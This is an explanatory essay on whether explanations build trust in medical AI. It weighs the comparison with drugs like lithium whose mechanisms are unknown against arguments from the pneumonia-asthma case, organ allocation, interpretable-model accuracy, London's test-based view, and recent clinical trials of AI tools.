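# Do explanations make people trust AI? The comparison with medicines whose workings are not understood

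## What trust, explanation and transparency mean, and where the medical comparison came from

Many AI systems give answers that nobody can trace back to reasons. A model trained on many X-rays may detect tumours very well even though its designers cannot say what it responds to in a given image. Engineers, regulators and ethicists have commonly assumed that this opacity keeps people from trusting AI, and that people would trust systems that could explain their answers. Sceptics reply that patients and doctors have long relied on drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, so their trust must rest on something else, perhaps test results or the people and institutions that vouch for a treatment. Most of the argument and evidence concerns medical AI, but the question applies to any AI system people depend on.

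Two patients illustrate the comparison. One has bipolar disorder, and his psychiatrist prescribes lithium, which steadies mood for reasons that remain uncertain. The other has a routine mammogram, which a deep learning model (a program whose rules are learned from many labelled examples) rates as suspicious. The radiologist sees the rating but not the reasons for it, and calls her back for more tests. In 2019, Massachusetts General Hospital was already running all of its roughly 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through such a model and passing the output to the radiologist, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*.

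### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means willingness to depend on someone or something when one could be harmed if it fails. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. If the lithium patient takes his tablets only because his family insists, and half believes that they do nothing, he relies on the drug without trusting it. He may also trust it but keep forgetting to take it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) draws a similar line between "doxastic" trust, based on belief, and "pragmatic" trust, based on action, and adds that different standards may apply to each. In experiments, a researcher who counts how often doctors follow a system's advice is measuring reliance, while a questionnaire about confidence measures something closer to trust.

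In the mammogram case, it is less clear who is trusting what. The patient may not know that a model looked at her scan. She depends on the radiologist, who depends on the model. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes this as a chain in which physicians decide whether to trust the output, and patients decide whether to trust their physicians' reliance on it. Some writers hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because a machine cannot betray anyone. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) suggest in response that people rely on the device and trust whoever supplied it. On that account, the lithium patient relies on the tablet and trusts the manufacturer. The definition above also allows trust in the machine, because researchers ask people about that in most of the experiments.

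A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 329 papers, shows that people can distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one. Doctors may reject a highly accurate model for predicting heart disease from genes, habits and metabolism because they cannot follow its logic, yet trust a poor model because it has an attractive interface. The survey cites one case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without making the tool significantly more accurate, so a rise in trust is not necessarily an improvement.

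The goal is well-placed trust, which means following a system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Duenser and Douglas use the terms "calibrated" and "warranted" for trust that matches what a system can do, and they note that too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. But an accurate overall opinion of a system is not quite enough. Suppose the mammogram model is right on 90 of every 100 scans. A radiologist who knows this and always follows the model has an accurate opinion of it, but she will still be wrong on ten scans. To do better, she needs some indication of which ten the model has got wrong. The psychiatrist has a related difficulty, because a trial can show how often lithium helps but not whether it will help this man.

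### What counts as an explanation

A black box is a system that produces outputs people can observe, by a process they cannot follow. This is different from secrecy. The idea entered legal scholarship through *Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2015), which sets aside algorithms that companies deliberately hide and describes two ways an algorithm can be opaque even to its makers. In a neural network, the relationships that the model has learned may be impossible to state. Price compares it to a radiologist with decades of experience who can tell a tumour from a harmless shadow but cannot say how. In a "random forest", which combines the predictions of many decision trees, one can list the factors and their weights, but the list is too complex for anyone to understand.

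Blackman and Veerapen (2025) argue in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that someone could in principle write out the inner workings of even the most complex program in full, but the result would be unintelligible. If so, opacity depends on the audience as well as on the system, and a model that its engineers can follow may be a black box to a patient.

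People use "explanation" for two different remedies. One is to build an interpretable model, simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. For example, a radiologist could retrace the steps of a short decision tree based on the size and edges of a lump and the patient's age, and object to one of them. The other is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterwards, usually by a simpler approximation of the system. For a mammogram this is typically a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Other methods list the factors for and against the output, or report what change in the patient's data would have reversed it. Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, built a prototype for diagnosing thyroid disease that gives clinicians both of these, along with similar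 past cases. Because a post hoc explanation is itself a model of the system, it can misdescribe how the system works even when the diagnosis is correct. A heat map also shows the radiologist only roughly where in the image the model's evidence lies, not what that evidence is.

Transparency is broader than explanation because it covers any disclosure about a system, including its data, tests, purpose and limits as well as its reasoning. Rubegni and colleagues use "design transparency" for information such as where the training data came from, what the algorithm is for, how accurate it is and how its developers validated it, meaning how they checked that it performs as claimed in its intended use. A developer could publish all of this without revealing the reasoning behind any single result. A patient taking lithium is in roughly the same position. He can read about doses and side effects in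 the leaflet, and his psychiatrist can look up the trials, but neither has a full account of the mechanism of action, the biological process by which the drug produces its effect.

Researchers define terms like "transparency" and "explainability" differently. Afroogh and colleagues treat interpretability as a part of explainability, and reserve "explainability" for accounts that cover a model's internal workings and its training. Blackman and Veerapen found authors using "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explicability" with meanings that overlap to varying degrees. Two writers who seem to disagree about whether transparency builds trust may be discussing different things, such as a heat map and a published trial.

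### Three claims in one sentence

"People will trust AI once it can explain itself" sounds like a single claim. In practice the debate runs three together.

The psychological claim, which experiments can test, is that explanations cause people to trust AI. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, calls this the "explainability-trust hypothesis", a name it takes from Kästner and colleagues, and reports that many studies assume it, openly or tacitly. Of 172 papers Duenser and Douglas reviewed that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics principles, 108 did so under transparency and explainability. The next most common headings, accountability and "reliability and safety", had 23 each. Many of the 108 simply assumed that explanations would build trust.

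The epistemological claim is that trust is justified only where there is an explanation. The *State of AI Ethics Report* asks whether it is ever permissible to trust an algorithm without being able to check that it is reliable and ethical, a question no survey of users could settle. The policy claim is that designers should therefore give explanations. Rubegni and colleagues cite the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which call transparency and explainability "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust". This wording bases a design recommendation on a prediction about how users will respond.

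*Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) reports a worry in the medical literature that black box systems "cannot, will not, and perhaps ought not to be trusted" by doctors or patients. "Will not" is a prediction about whether people will trust these systems, while "ought not" is a judgement about whether they have good reason to. The prediction could be wrong even if the judgement is right. A heat map might reassure the woman with the mammogram without giving her better grounds for confidence. An explanation might also be what a careful radiologist needs but make no impression on a hurried one.

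The policy claim is even less closely tied to the psychological claim that explanations raise trust. If explanations raised trust in bad systems as readily as in good ones, requiring them could do harm even though the psychological claim was true. But designers might owe people explanations even if those explanations do nothing for trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* stresses that an explanation can expose a fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so a good explanation should sometimes lower trust.

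If patients trust lithium without knowing its mechanism, then an explanation of the mechanism is not necessary for trust. *Trust in AI* (2022), which is a different paper from the survey by Afroogh and colleagues with the same main title, argues similarly that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. But patients might trust lithium more if someone could tell them how it worked, so the example leaves open whether explanations add to trust. It also doesn't show that the patients' trust is justified. To show that, the sceptic needs a further premise, such as that trials alone are good enough grounds for trust.

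### Where the comparison came from

An early version of the comparison with medicines appears in a footnote to Price's 2015 article. Price asked whether doctors and patients would accept advice that no one can explain, and suggested that they already accept treatments while knowing relatively little about the evidence for them. The footnote cites an editorial noting that the mechanism of many drugs is unknown, and a survey in which American physicians correctly identified whether the regulator had approved a drug for a particular use only 55% of the time on average. Price called this reply "somewhat cynical" and thought that some knowledge was probably better than none. A doctor who does not know how a drug works may still know that it passed its trials, but the survey suggests that many doctors are also unsure what the regulator has approved. That makes it harder to argue that their trust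 comes from studying test results.

In 2019 the comparison moved into the main text. The philosopher Alex John London used it to argue that tested accuracy matters more than explanation. Separately, Feldman, Aldana and Stein (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Space*, wrote of "the black box nature of medicine itself" and proposed that the ways people come to trust medicine could serve as models for AI. Both start from the observation that the workings of some treatments are not understood, but they propose different substitutes for explanation.

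Others made related points at about the same time, not all of them reassuring. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) warned that people take on such a debt when they accept a machine's correct answers without looking for the theory behind them. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a study of a hospital tool called Sepsis Watch, the poorly understood thing is an illness, whereas for London and Feldman it was chiefly the treatment. Doctors have a poor understanding of the causes and mechanisms of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study's title quotes a member of the hospital team. It recommended looking for other ways to achieve the values behind explainable AI, rather than giving up on them. An undated article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, uses antidepressants as its example and adds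 that society manages the risk of such drugs by requiring thorough tests before they go on sale.

Afroogh and colleagues stated the comparison most compactly in 2024, in a passage on why distrust of AI is hard to reduce. They note that researchers doubt how much explanations help in general, that patients, as Feldman observed, trust medical interventions despite often not understanding the mechanisms, and that the best level of transparency is hard to determine. The point about patients leads them to ask why we should suppose that people distrust AI, relative to medicine, because it lacks explanations. The question is fair, but the passage contains no new data on patients. Elsewhere in the survey, they name transparency and explainability as the most important factors of trust in healthcare and cite studies in which explanations did increase trust, without resolving the disagreement.

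Specialists have not agreed on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases on 1 May 2024, with no limit on dates, for peer-reviewed publications arguing either side. Papers had to give reasons for their position, not just list an advantage of explainable systems. The search found 34 publications, spread over six years and 25 journals. A running tally of those in favour minus those opposed showed neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The tally counts positions and does not measure the strength of the evidence behind them, and trust is only one of the review's nine themes, which also include informed consent and legal liability.

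London and Luciano Floridi kept recurring as the figureheads of two camps. London stands for the camp that the review calls reliabilist, which puts accuracy first. Floridi stands for the principlists, who would add explainability to the four traditional principles of biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The same question can appear on both sides. Feldman and colleagues ask in their abstract how people can trust their lives to decisions whose pathways are "unknown and impenetrable", and answer that medicine has always required something of the kind. Blackman and Veerapen's table of arguments about trust lists that question as an argument that explainability is needed.

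## The view that explanation is what earns trust

Calls for medical computer programs to explain their conclusions predate today's neural networks. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, argued that people come to trust a system through both the quality of its results and a "clear description of how they were derived". He was writing about expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, and he compared them with a human consultant. A doctor who consults a colleague asks whether he considered some factor, or how much a particular finding mattered, and expects him to show that sound medical principles led to his answer. Swartout thought most physicians would reject a program that could not do the same.

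Swartout's test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it proposed temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient would soon have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could apply its rule even if that reason was not included in it, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout therefore distinguished describing what a program did from justifying it. XPLAIN generated the advisory program from medical facts and principles, and recorded how each step followed from them.

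Nobody can keep such a record for a deep learning model, because nobody derives its rules from medical principles. A heat map is a partial description, in Swartout's sense. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) complain that researchers on explainable AI seldom distinguish explanation from justification, and favour explanation when they do.

The demand became a general principle of AI ethics in 2018, when Luciano Floridi and colleagues published a framework called AI4People, with "explicability" as its fifth principle. A year later the European Union's expert group on AI, whose members included Floridi, made explicability one of the four principles in its ethics guidelines. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) identify two ideas in explicability: intelligibility, which concerns how a system works, and accountability,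 which concerns who is responsible for how it works. But a hospital could meet the demand for accountability by naming someone responsible for a black box. The case for intelligibility needs further arguments, and its defenders have offered four.

### Errors that accuracy tests miss

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an American project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

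The project was also testing a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk of dying was lower than the general population's. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to admit, asthmatics would have missed the care that lowered their risk.

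Nobody saw the neural network itself make this mistake, though later accounts sometimes say it did. The team inferred that if the rule-based system had picked up the pattern, the network must have too. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they could not tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

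Their caution looks reasonable in hindsight. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of interpretable model to records of 14,199 patients from the project. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is whether the patient died, each xⱼ is a factor such as age or temperature, and g converts a probability into a risk score. Each factor contributes through its own curve fⱼ, a few pairs of factors contribute jointly, and the model adds everything to a baseline β₀. A doctor can therefore look at the curves one at a time. The asthma pattern appeared again. So did lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed and which the researchers suspected had the same cause.

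Blackman and Veerapen quote Alex John London's reply that the model was correct for a different question. Calling it biased assumes that it should have estimated patients' risk apart from the care they currently receive. The data recorded deaths under standard care, where asthmatics did have a lower risk. With fuller records of treatment, London adds, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He concludes that developers should work out which question they can answer with their data, test the model on that question and use it for nothing else.

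Caruana accepts that a model's correctness depends on its use. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) allows that an insurer setting money aside for future claims would want the model to count asthma as it did, and Caruana (2022) again calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. But he draws the opposite conclusion to London's, that somebody has to know what a model has learned before deciding whether it suits a particular use.

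The two agree about the model but disagree about how to catch a mismatch between a model and its purpose. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this mismatch because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. A trial in which the model decided who was admitted might have caught it, but only by sending some asthmatics home. The readable rule exposed it at a project meeting, before any patient was at risk. Caruana's position on this point seems stronger to me, although the rule only raised the question. Doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics answered it, and they could not determine from the data how high the corrected risk should be. The warning came from a second model trained on the same data, so a developer could use a readable model as a check and still deploy the black box. That check would have been incomplete here because the rule-based system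 missed the pattern for chest pain.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) build a broader defence of explanation on this kind of screening. They argue that there is no need to choose between trials and explanations. Rigorous evaluation should be the default, they say, and explanations cannot replace it. But trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, and drug trials usually fail. These are reasons not to start many trials of systems whose workings are entirely unknown. Developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial, or to decide which patient characteristics to balance between its arms. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may need no explanation, but a tool that predicts complications may need one if doctors are to judge the reasons behind a predicted risk.

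Plausibility can be a misleading test, however. The asthma rule looked absurd but was true of the data, and a real connection unknown to medicine would look absurd too. A strange explanation is therefore a better reason to investigate a model than to discard it. Developers also do most of this screening, so patients and doctors could benefit from it without ever seeing an explanation. The argument therefore shows how explanations make systems more trustworthy, but not whether they make people trust those systems more.

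### What doctors owe their patients

Other defenders argue from medical practice. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, bases his argument on what he calls the Core Claim, that nobody can treat patients effectively, or respect their dignity and autonomy, without "being able to explain medical diagnosis or treatment recommendation". A doctor who relays a black box's output cannot explain it, however reliable it is.

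Chan gives two reasons for the claim, the first about diagnosis and the second about treatment. Some patients deny bad news because they lack information, and a doctor who can explain how she reached the diagnosis may remove doubts that would otherwise delay treatment. Understanding why they received the news also gives patients some dignity. When it comes to treatment, a doctor has to help the patient choose among options, which is difficult if she doesn't know why the system ranked one above another. She then has to persuade the patient to persevere through side effects, and Chan cites evidence that patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to keep to their treatment. He denies that prescribing lithium breaks the same rule, since the psychiatrist knows which facts about the patient count in favour of the drug.

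He permits black boxes in two situations. In the first, the doctor uses the system as a "co-pilot", as a writer uses a spellchecker. It suggests something she had overlooked, and she confirms it from her own knowledge. In the second, the patient's condition is so desperate that there is little to lose by giving up explanation. The patient must then give informed consent, under conditions like those for experimental therapies.

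The co-pilot rule is more restrictive than it sounds, because doctors have no independent way to confirm answers that no doctor could have found. Chan recognises that people want these systems largely for such answers. He also concedes that confirmation may not be independent in practice, since doctors may lean towards agreeing with a system they know to be accurate. He suggests that novices, who are probably the most susceptible, hold off until they have more experience. The woman with the suspicious mammogram presents a milder difficulty. Her case suggests that an answer can be confirmed without being explained, since a biopsy could confirm the model's rating without anyone learning what the model had responded to.

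Blackman and Veerapen reply to arguments of this kind by pointing to diagnoses that doctors already make without a full explanation. Some illnesses are "idiopathic", meaning that no cause is known. Doctors diagnose others by exclusion, after ruling out the alternatives. Blackman and Veerapen found nothing in the literature to suggest that either practice undermines informed consent, and they suspect a double standard. They also argue that if the doctor has other evidence to go on, she can explain her own reasoning with or without an explanation from the AI, and that if she has none, she cannot judge the AI's explanation, so it adds nothing.

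The dilemma leaves out the common case of a doctor who knows too little to reach a diagnosis alone but enough to recognise a bad reason for one. The doctors on the pneumonia project could not have matched the network's predictions, but they could see what was wrong with the rule about asthma. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar case at the bedside, where an explanation may show that the system treated a laboratory result as harmless when the doctor finds it worrying. She then has grounds to distrust that prediction. The comparison with diagnosis by exclusion is also imperfect, because a doctor who diagnoses that way can at least list what she ruled out.

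Blackman and Veerapen have a stronger case on informed consent. Patients routinely consent to treatment on the basis of its risks and benefits, without an account of the mechanism, and a hospital can state the error rate of a black box. Chan's point about dignity still stands, but it concerns good care and would hold even if explanations had no effect on trust. According to a source he quotes on how doctors communicate, patients have more faith in a doctor who admits to not knowing an answer and promises to look into it than in one who brushes the question aside. A frank "I don't know why the system flagged this, but I will check" might therefore earn some trust as well, even without an explanation.

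### Contesting a decision

People most need reasons when a decision goes against them. Rueda and colleagues make this argument about scarce medical resources, using donated livers as their example. For about two decades, most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, estimating that risk with a score called MELD. The score is based on three measurements that a rejected patient can see: creatinine, bilirubin and a test of blood clotting. The United Kingdom later adopted a system with 28 variables, seven about the donor and 21 about the recipient, which aims to send each liver to the person in whom it will last longest. This system is harder to follow, but each variable has a linear relationship to the result, so its weight can still be worked out.

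Researchers have since trained neural networks to match donors with recipients, and these predict survival better than the linear scores, but how much each variable contributed is unknown. Designers can leave out ethnicity, occupation and place of residence, but a combination of clinical variables may encode the same information, and nobody can measure how much it affects the ranking. A patient who loses a place on the list, and perhaps dies as a result, cannot find out whether something irrelevant counted against them. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters greatly if justice is about outcomes, since better matching gets more years of life from each organ. But they think justice also requires a fair procedure, and that an opaque ranking fails this separate requirement.

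Blackman and Veerapen object that critics often write as if a black box must also make the decision by itself. If a committee makes the decision and treats the prediction as one input, patients can still ask for the committee's reasons and appeal against them. Auditors can compare results across social groups without examining the model's inner workings, and an explainable model trained on skewed data will be skewed too.

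The strength of this reply depends on how closely the committee follows the score. If it nearly always does, its real reason for a refusal will be that the score was low. The patient could then challenge a wrongly entered blood test but not the weight the system gave it. Rueda and colleagues would not ban opaque systems. They distinguish a prediction from a decision, and they would let hospitals use an opaque system if patients could learn why the hospital adopted it, what precautions its designers took against bias and which ethical criteria governed the allocation. They also see little harm in opacity when every patient can be treated, as when three livers are available for three compatible patients. The public may be even less concerned about opacity. Rueda and colleagues cite a study with citizens' juries in which most jurors, who were not themselves waiting for a transplant, preferred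 accuracy to explanation for kidney transplants, though the jurors preferred explanation for criminal justice.

### Accurate systems that doctors leave unused

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that an accurate system helps no one if clinicians ignore it, and that clinicians may prefer a less accurate system that they can interpret. If that preference is widespread, designers have a reason to satisfy it, even if it is only a prejudice.

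Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 80 cases out of 100. A black box is right in 95, but doctors follow it in only 40 and rely on their own judgement in the other 60. If the doctors and the system are each equally accurate in both groups of cases, 86 decisions will be correct (38 from the system and 48 from the doctors). On the same assumption, an interpretable system that is right in only 90 cases, but which doctors follow in 80, produces 88 correct decisions. London had called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate tools lead to avoidable deaths. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be lethal if it ignores what doctors do with the output.

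They then argue that the preference may be justified. Better diagnosis does not automatically lead to better health, because much depends on how doctors interpret a result and what they do next. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI tool only to point out suspicious regions of a slide, which they would then examine themselves, and one said the tool didn't have to be very accurate. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is most common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

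The argument's obvious weakness is that preferences change. Doctors who are wary of a black box today might accept it after a convincing trial, or once their colleagues have used it for a few years. Designers who had settled for the less accurate system would then have given up accuracy for nothing. The argument also assumes that explanations lead doctors to follow good advice more often. If explanations also led them to follow bad advice more often, the arithmetic above would no longer hold. Of the four arguments, this one depends most directly on the psychological claim, so it is the most vulnerable to experimental evidence.

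### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

Much of the dispute rests on the assumption that interpretable models perform worse. The American defence research agency DARPA wrote of an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability when it announced a research programme on explainable AI in 2016. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Hatherley and colleagues summarise, calls the trade-off a myth. She argues that simple models can match deep neural networks once the data are suitably prepared, particularly when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure, as they often do in medicine. Simple models may even do better in the end, because analysts who can see how a model works can improve the data for the next version. Rudin would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless developers had shown that no interpretable model could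 match them.

The pneumonia study supports her for data of that kind. The additive model with paired factors scored 0.858, slightly ahead of two less readable methods, boosted trees (0.849) and random forests (0.846), and according to Caruana it was as accurate as the best of the original neural networks. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.783, almost the same as boosted trees (0.784). Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use. The readmission model, however, had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with three patients, showing the six terms that added most to each one's risk, but probably no one could follow the whole model. Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing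 by itself. Rudin and a co-author point to studies that made image-recognition models more interpretable without a significant loss of accuracy, but the evidence from hospital records does not show whether this can be done for mammograms.

Blackman and Veerapen argue, against Rudin, that requiring a model to be explainable cannot raise the best performance available for a task and may lower it. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all the algorithms that could perform the task, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall, even though a particular explainable model may outperform a particular black box. Rudin's supporters say that simpler models are less prone to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data that do not recur elsewhere. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers have other protections against this, such as testing a model on data held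 back from training.

The point is mathematically sound, but less follows from it than they suggest. It doesn't establish the size of the loss, which may be zero, as it roughly was for pneumonia. It also concerns the best possible algorithm, whereas a hospital gets the best one its developers can find with limited data and time, and a restriction can sometimes help them find a better one. Which algorithm is best also depends on the measure. If Caruana and colleagues corrected the asthma term in their model, its score on the old hospital records would probably fall, because asthmatics in those records died less often, but the corrected model would still be safer for deciding whom to admit.

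## The view that tested performance is enough

Alex John London would base trust in medical AI on test results. Defenders of explanation argue that it need not reduce accuracy much, but in 2019 London questioned whether medicine should accept even a small loss. Other writers have since extended his position in two directions.

### London's argument

London grants that people have connected trust with explanation since antiquity. Aristotle observed that someone with experience may know that chicken keeps people healthy, while a physician also knows that this is because chicken is a lean meat. London's modern example of someone with this kind of knowledge is the structural engineer, and he thinks doctors seldom have it. His argument has five steps.

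1. Explanation is a good basis for trust where experts know the causes at work. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will bear its load. Her explanation shows other people which parts of the design are negotiable, and lets them hold her responsible for avoidable errors.
2. Medicine often lacks such knowledge. Doctors may not know how a disease develops or why a treatment works, as with lithium.
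3. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, findings from careful tests are more reliable than the theories offered to explain them. A randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, can show that a drug works even if every theory about it is wrong.
4. Trust in medical AI should therefore depend mainly on how accurate a system proves in tests, compared with the alternatives.
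5. A deep learning model finds associations, which may not reflect causes, so success at one task is no evidence of success at another. Regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed its tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

London's charge of "lethal prejudice" is part of the fourth step. A less accurate system misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests, and he wants proof that a simpler system has benefits large enough to make up for these errors.

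As evidence for the third step, he cites treatments that harmed patients even though the theories behind them were plausible. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Doctors also gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, because of a theory about how cancer drugs act. That treatment also harmed patients and used up scarce resources. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements developed the disease and died more often than those who did not. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most presumably had a theory behind them.

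These cases show that a theory cannot replace a test, but a tested treatment could still benefit from an explanation. Cinà and colleagues want both tests and explanations, so they could accept every one of these cases. The theories were also about disease, whereas an explanation of an AI system is about the system. It can correctly describe what a model responds to even if no one in medicine knows why the pattern exists.

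London replies that people are tempted to mistake the associations in a readable model for causes. He cites a model that linked a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. The link is easy to understand, but a doctor cannot learn from it how to keep a patient from coming back. The danger is real, though the doctors in the pneumonia project used a readable association to question a model, not to choose a treatment.

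He also denies that human judgement is any more transparent. Doctors routinely adjust the findings of trials for a patient's age or other illnesses, and often no one can say exactly how. An algorithm can at least be run on thousands of cases and corrected. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls the reasoning behind this position a consistency argument, on which AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

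However, the comparison between doctor and machine has to be fair. Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, considers a machine that succeeds in 90% of operations and a doctor who succeeds in 80%. Those figures do not show that the machine is better if the doctor treats the most difficult patients.

### From accuracy to better health

London wants more evidence than accuracy on stored cases. Before hospitals adopt a system, he wants trials that compare it with standard care and measure results that matter to patients, followed by regular audits. Hatherley and colleagues object that accurate diagnosis may not improve health. This objection therefore applies less to London than to a hospital that buys a system because of its accuracy score. Recent trials suggest that such a hospital could easily get less benefit than it expected.

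Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Cardiovascular Disease Detection With an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested a stethoscope with algorithms for detecting heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that the trial randomly assigned 96 British general practices, with 701,933 registered patients, to receive the device and training in its use, while 109 practices continued as usual. Practices with the device made new diagnoses of heart failure 0.94 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no clear effect.

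Doctors used the AI-enabled stethoscope for nearly 13,000 examinations in a year, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. In NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, Kelshiker says that some practices used it less over time because it added steps to appointments and did not fit well with their record systems, so the algorithms were apparently not at fault. The patients examined with it had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure, but the trial randomised practices, not patients, so the difference may partly reflect whom the doctors chose to examine. The low use is a problem for the view that accuracy is enough, but it does not support the case for explanations either, since explaining the algorithms' reasoning would not have made appointments any shorter.

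AI has done better in breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a Swedish trial of 105,915 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, is a better sign. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a figure 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The woman with the suspicious mammogram would have some reason to welcome such a system, though neither result shows that it saves lives.

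*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main measure, but that measure usually concerned the process of care, such as the time taken to obtain or assess a scan, rather than patients' health. But when the reviewers pooled trials of systems that support decisions using medical images, major events such as heart attacks were 26% less common with AI than with routine care. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low across outcomes, and judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias. By London's standard, then, few AI systems in heart care yet warrant much trust.

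### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

When an AI system has passed its tests, a doctor still has to decide whether to believe its result for a particular patient. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that she can be justified in believing it without knowing how the system works. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, people form justified beliefs by eyesight without knowing how vision works.

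Durán and Jongsma imagine a black box that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version of the theory, which Durán developed earlier with Nico Formanek, compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

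A good record therefore counts only if it comes from reliability rather than luck. The inequality does not specify how reliable a system must be. A dosing program that was right 70% of the time might satisfy it, but nobody should accept chemotherapy on that basis.

They use four indicators to distinguish reliability from luck, none of which requires anyone to look inside the system. Developers check the program against known solutions and experimental data. They test its robustness, to see whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how they built it. They also consider its record of successes and failures in use, and ask experts to judge the program.

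In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) doubt that these indicators would catch overtreatment. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient recovers and the operation looks like a success. Only a randomised trial can show that patients would have done as well without the operation. They also point out that Durán and Jongsma say reliability does not require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency necessary for reliability.

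In *Response to our reviewers*, also from 2021, Durán and Jongsma reply that their list is open and unranked, so others can add indicators. This allows trials to be included, but it also makes the theory less informative. Two hospitals could agree that reliability justifies belief but give weight to different indicators, and so disagree about whether a particular system is reliable.

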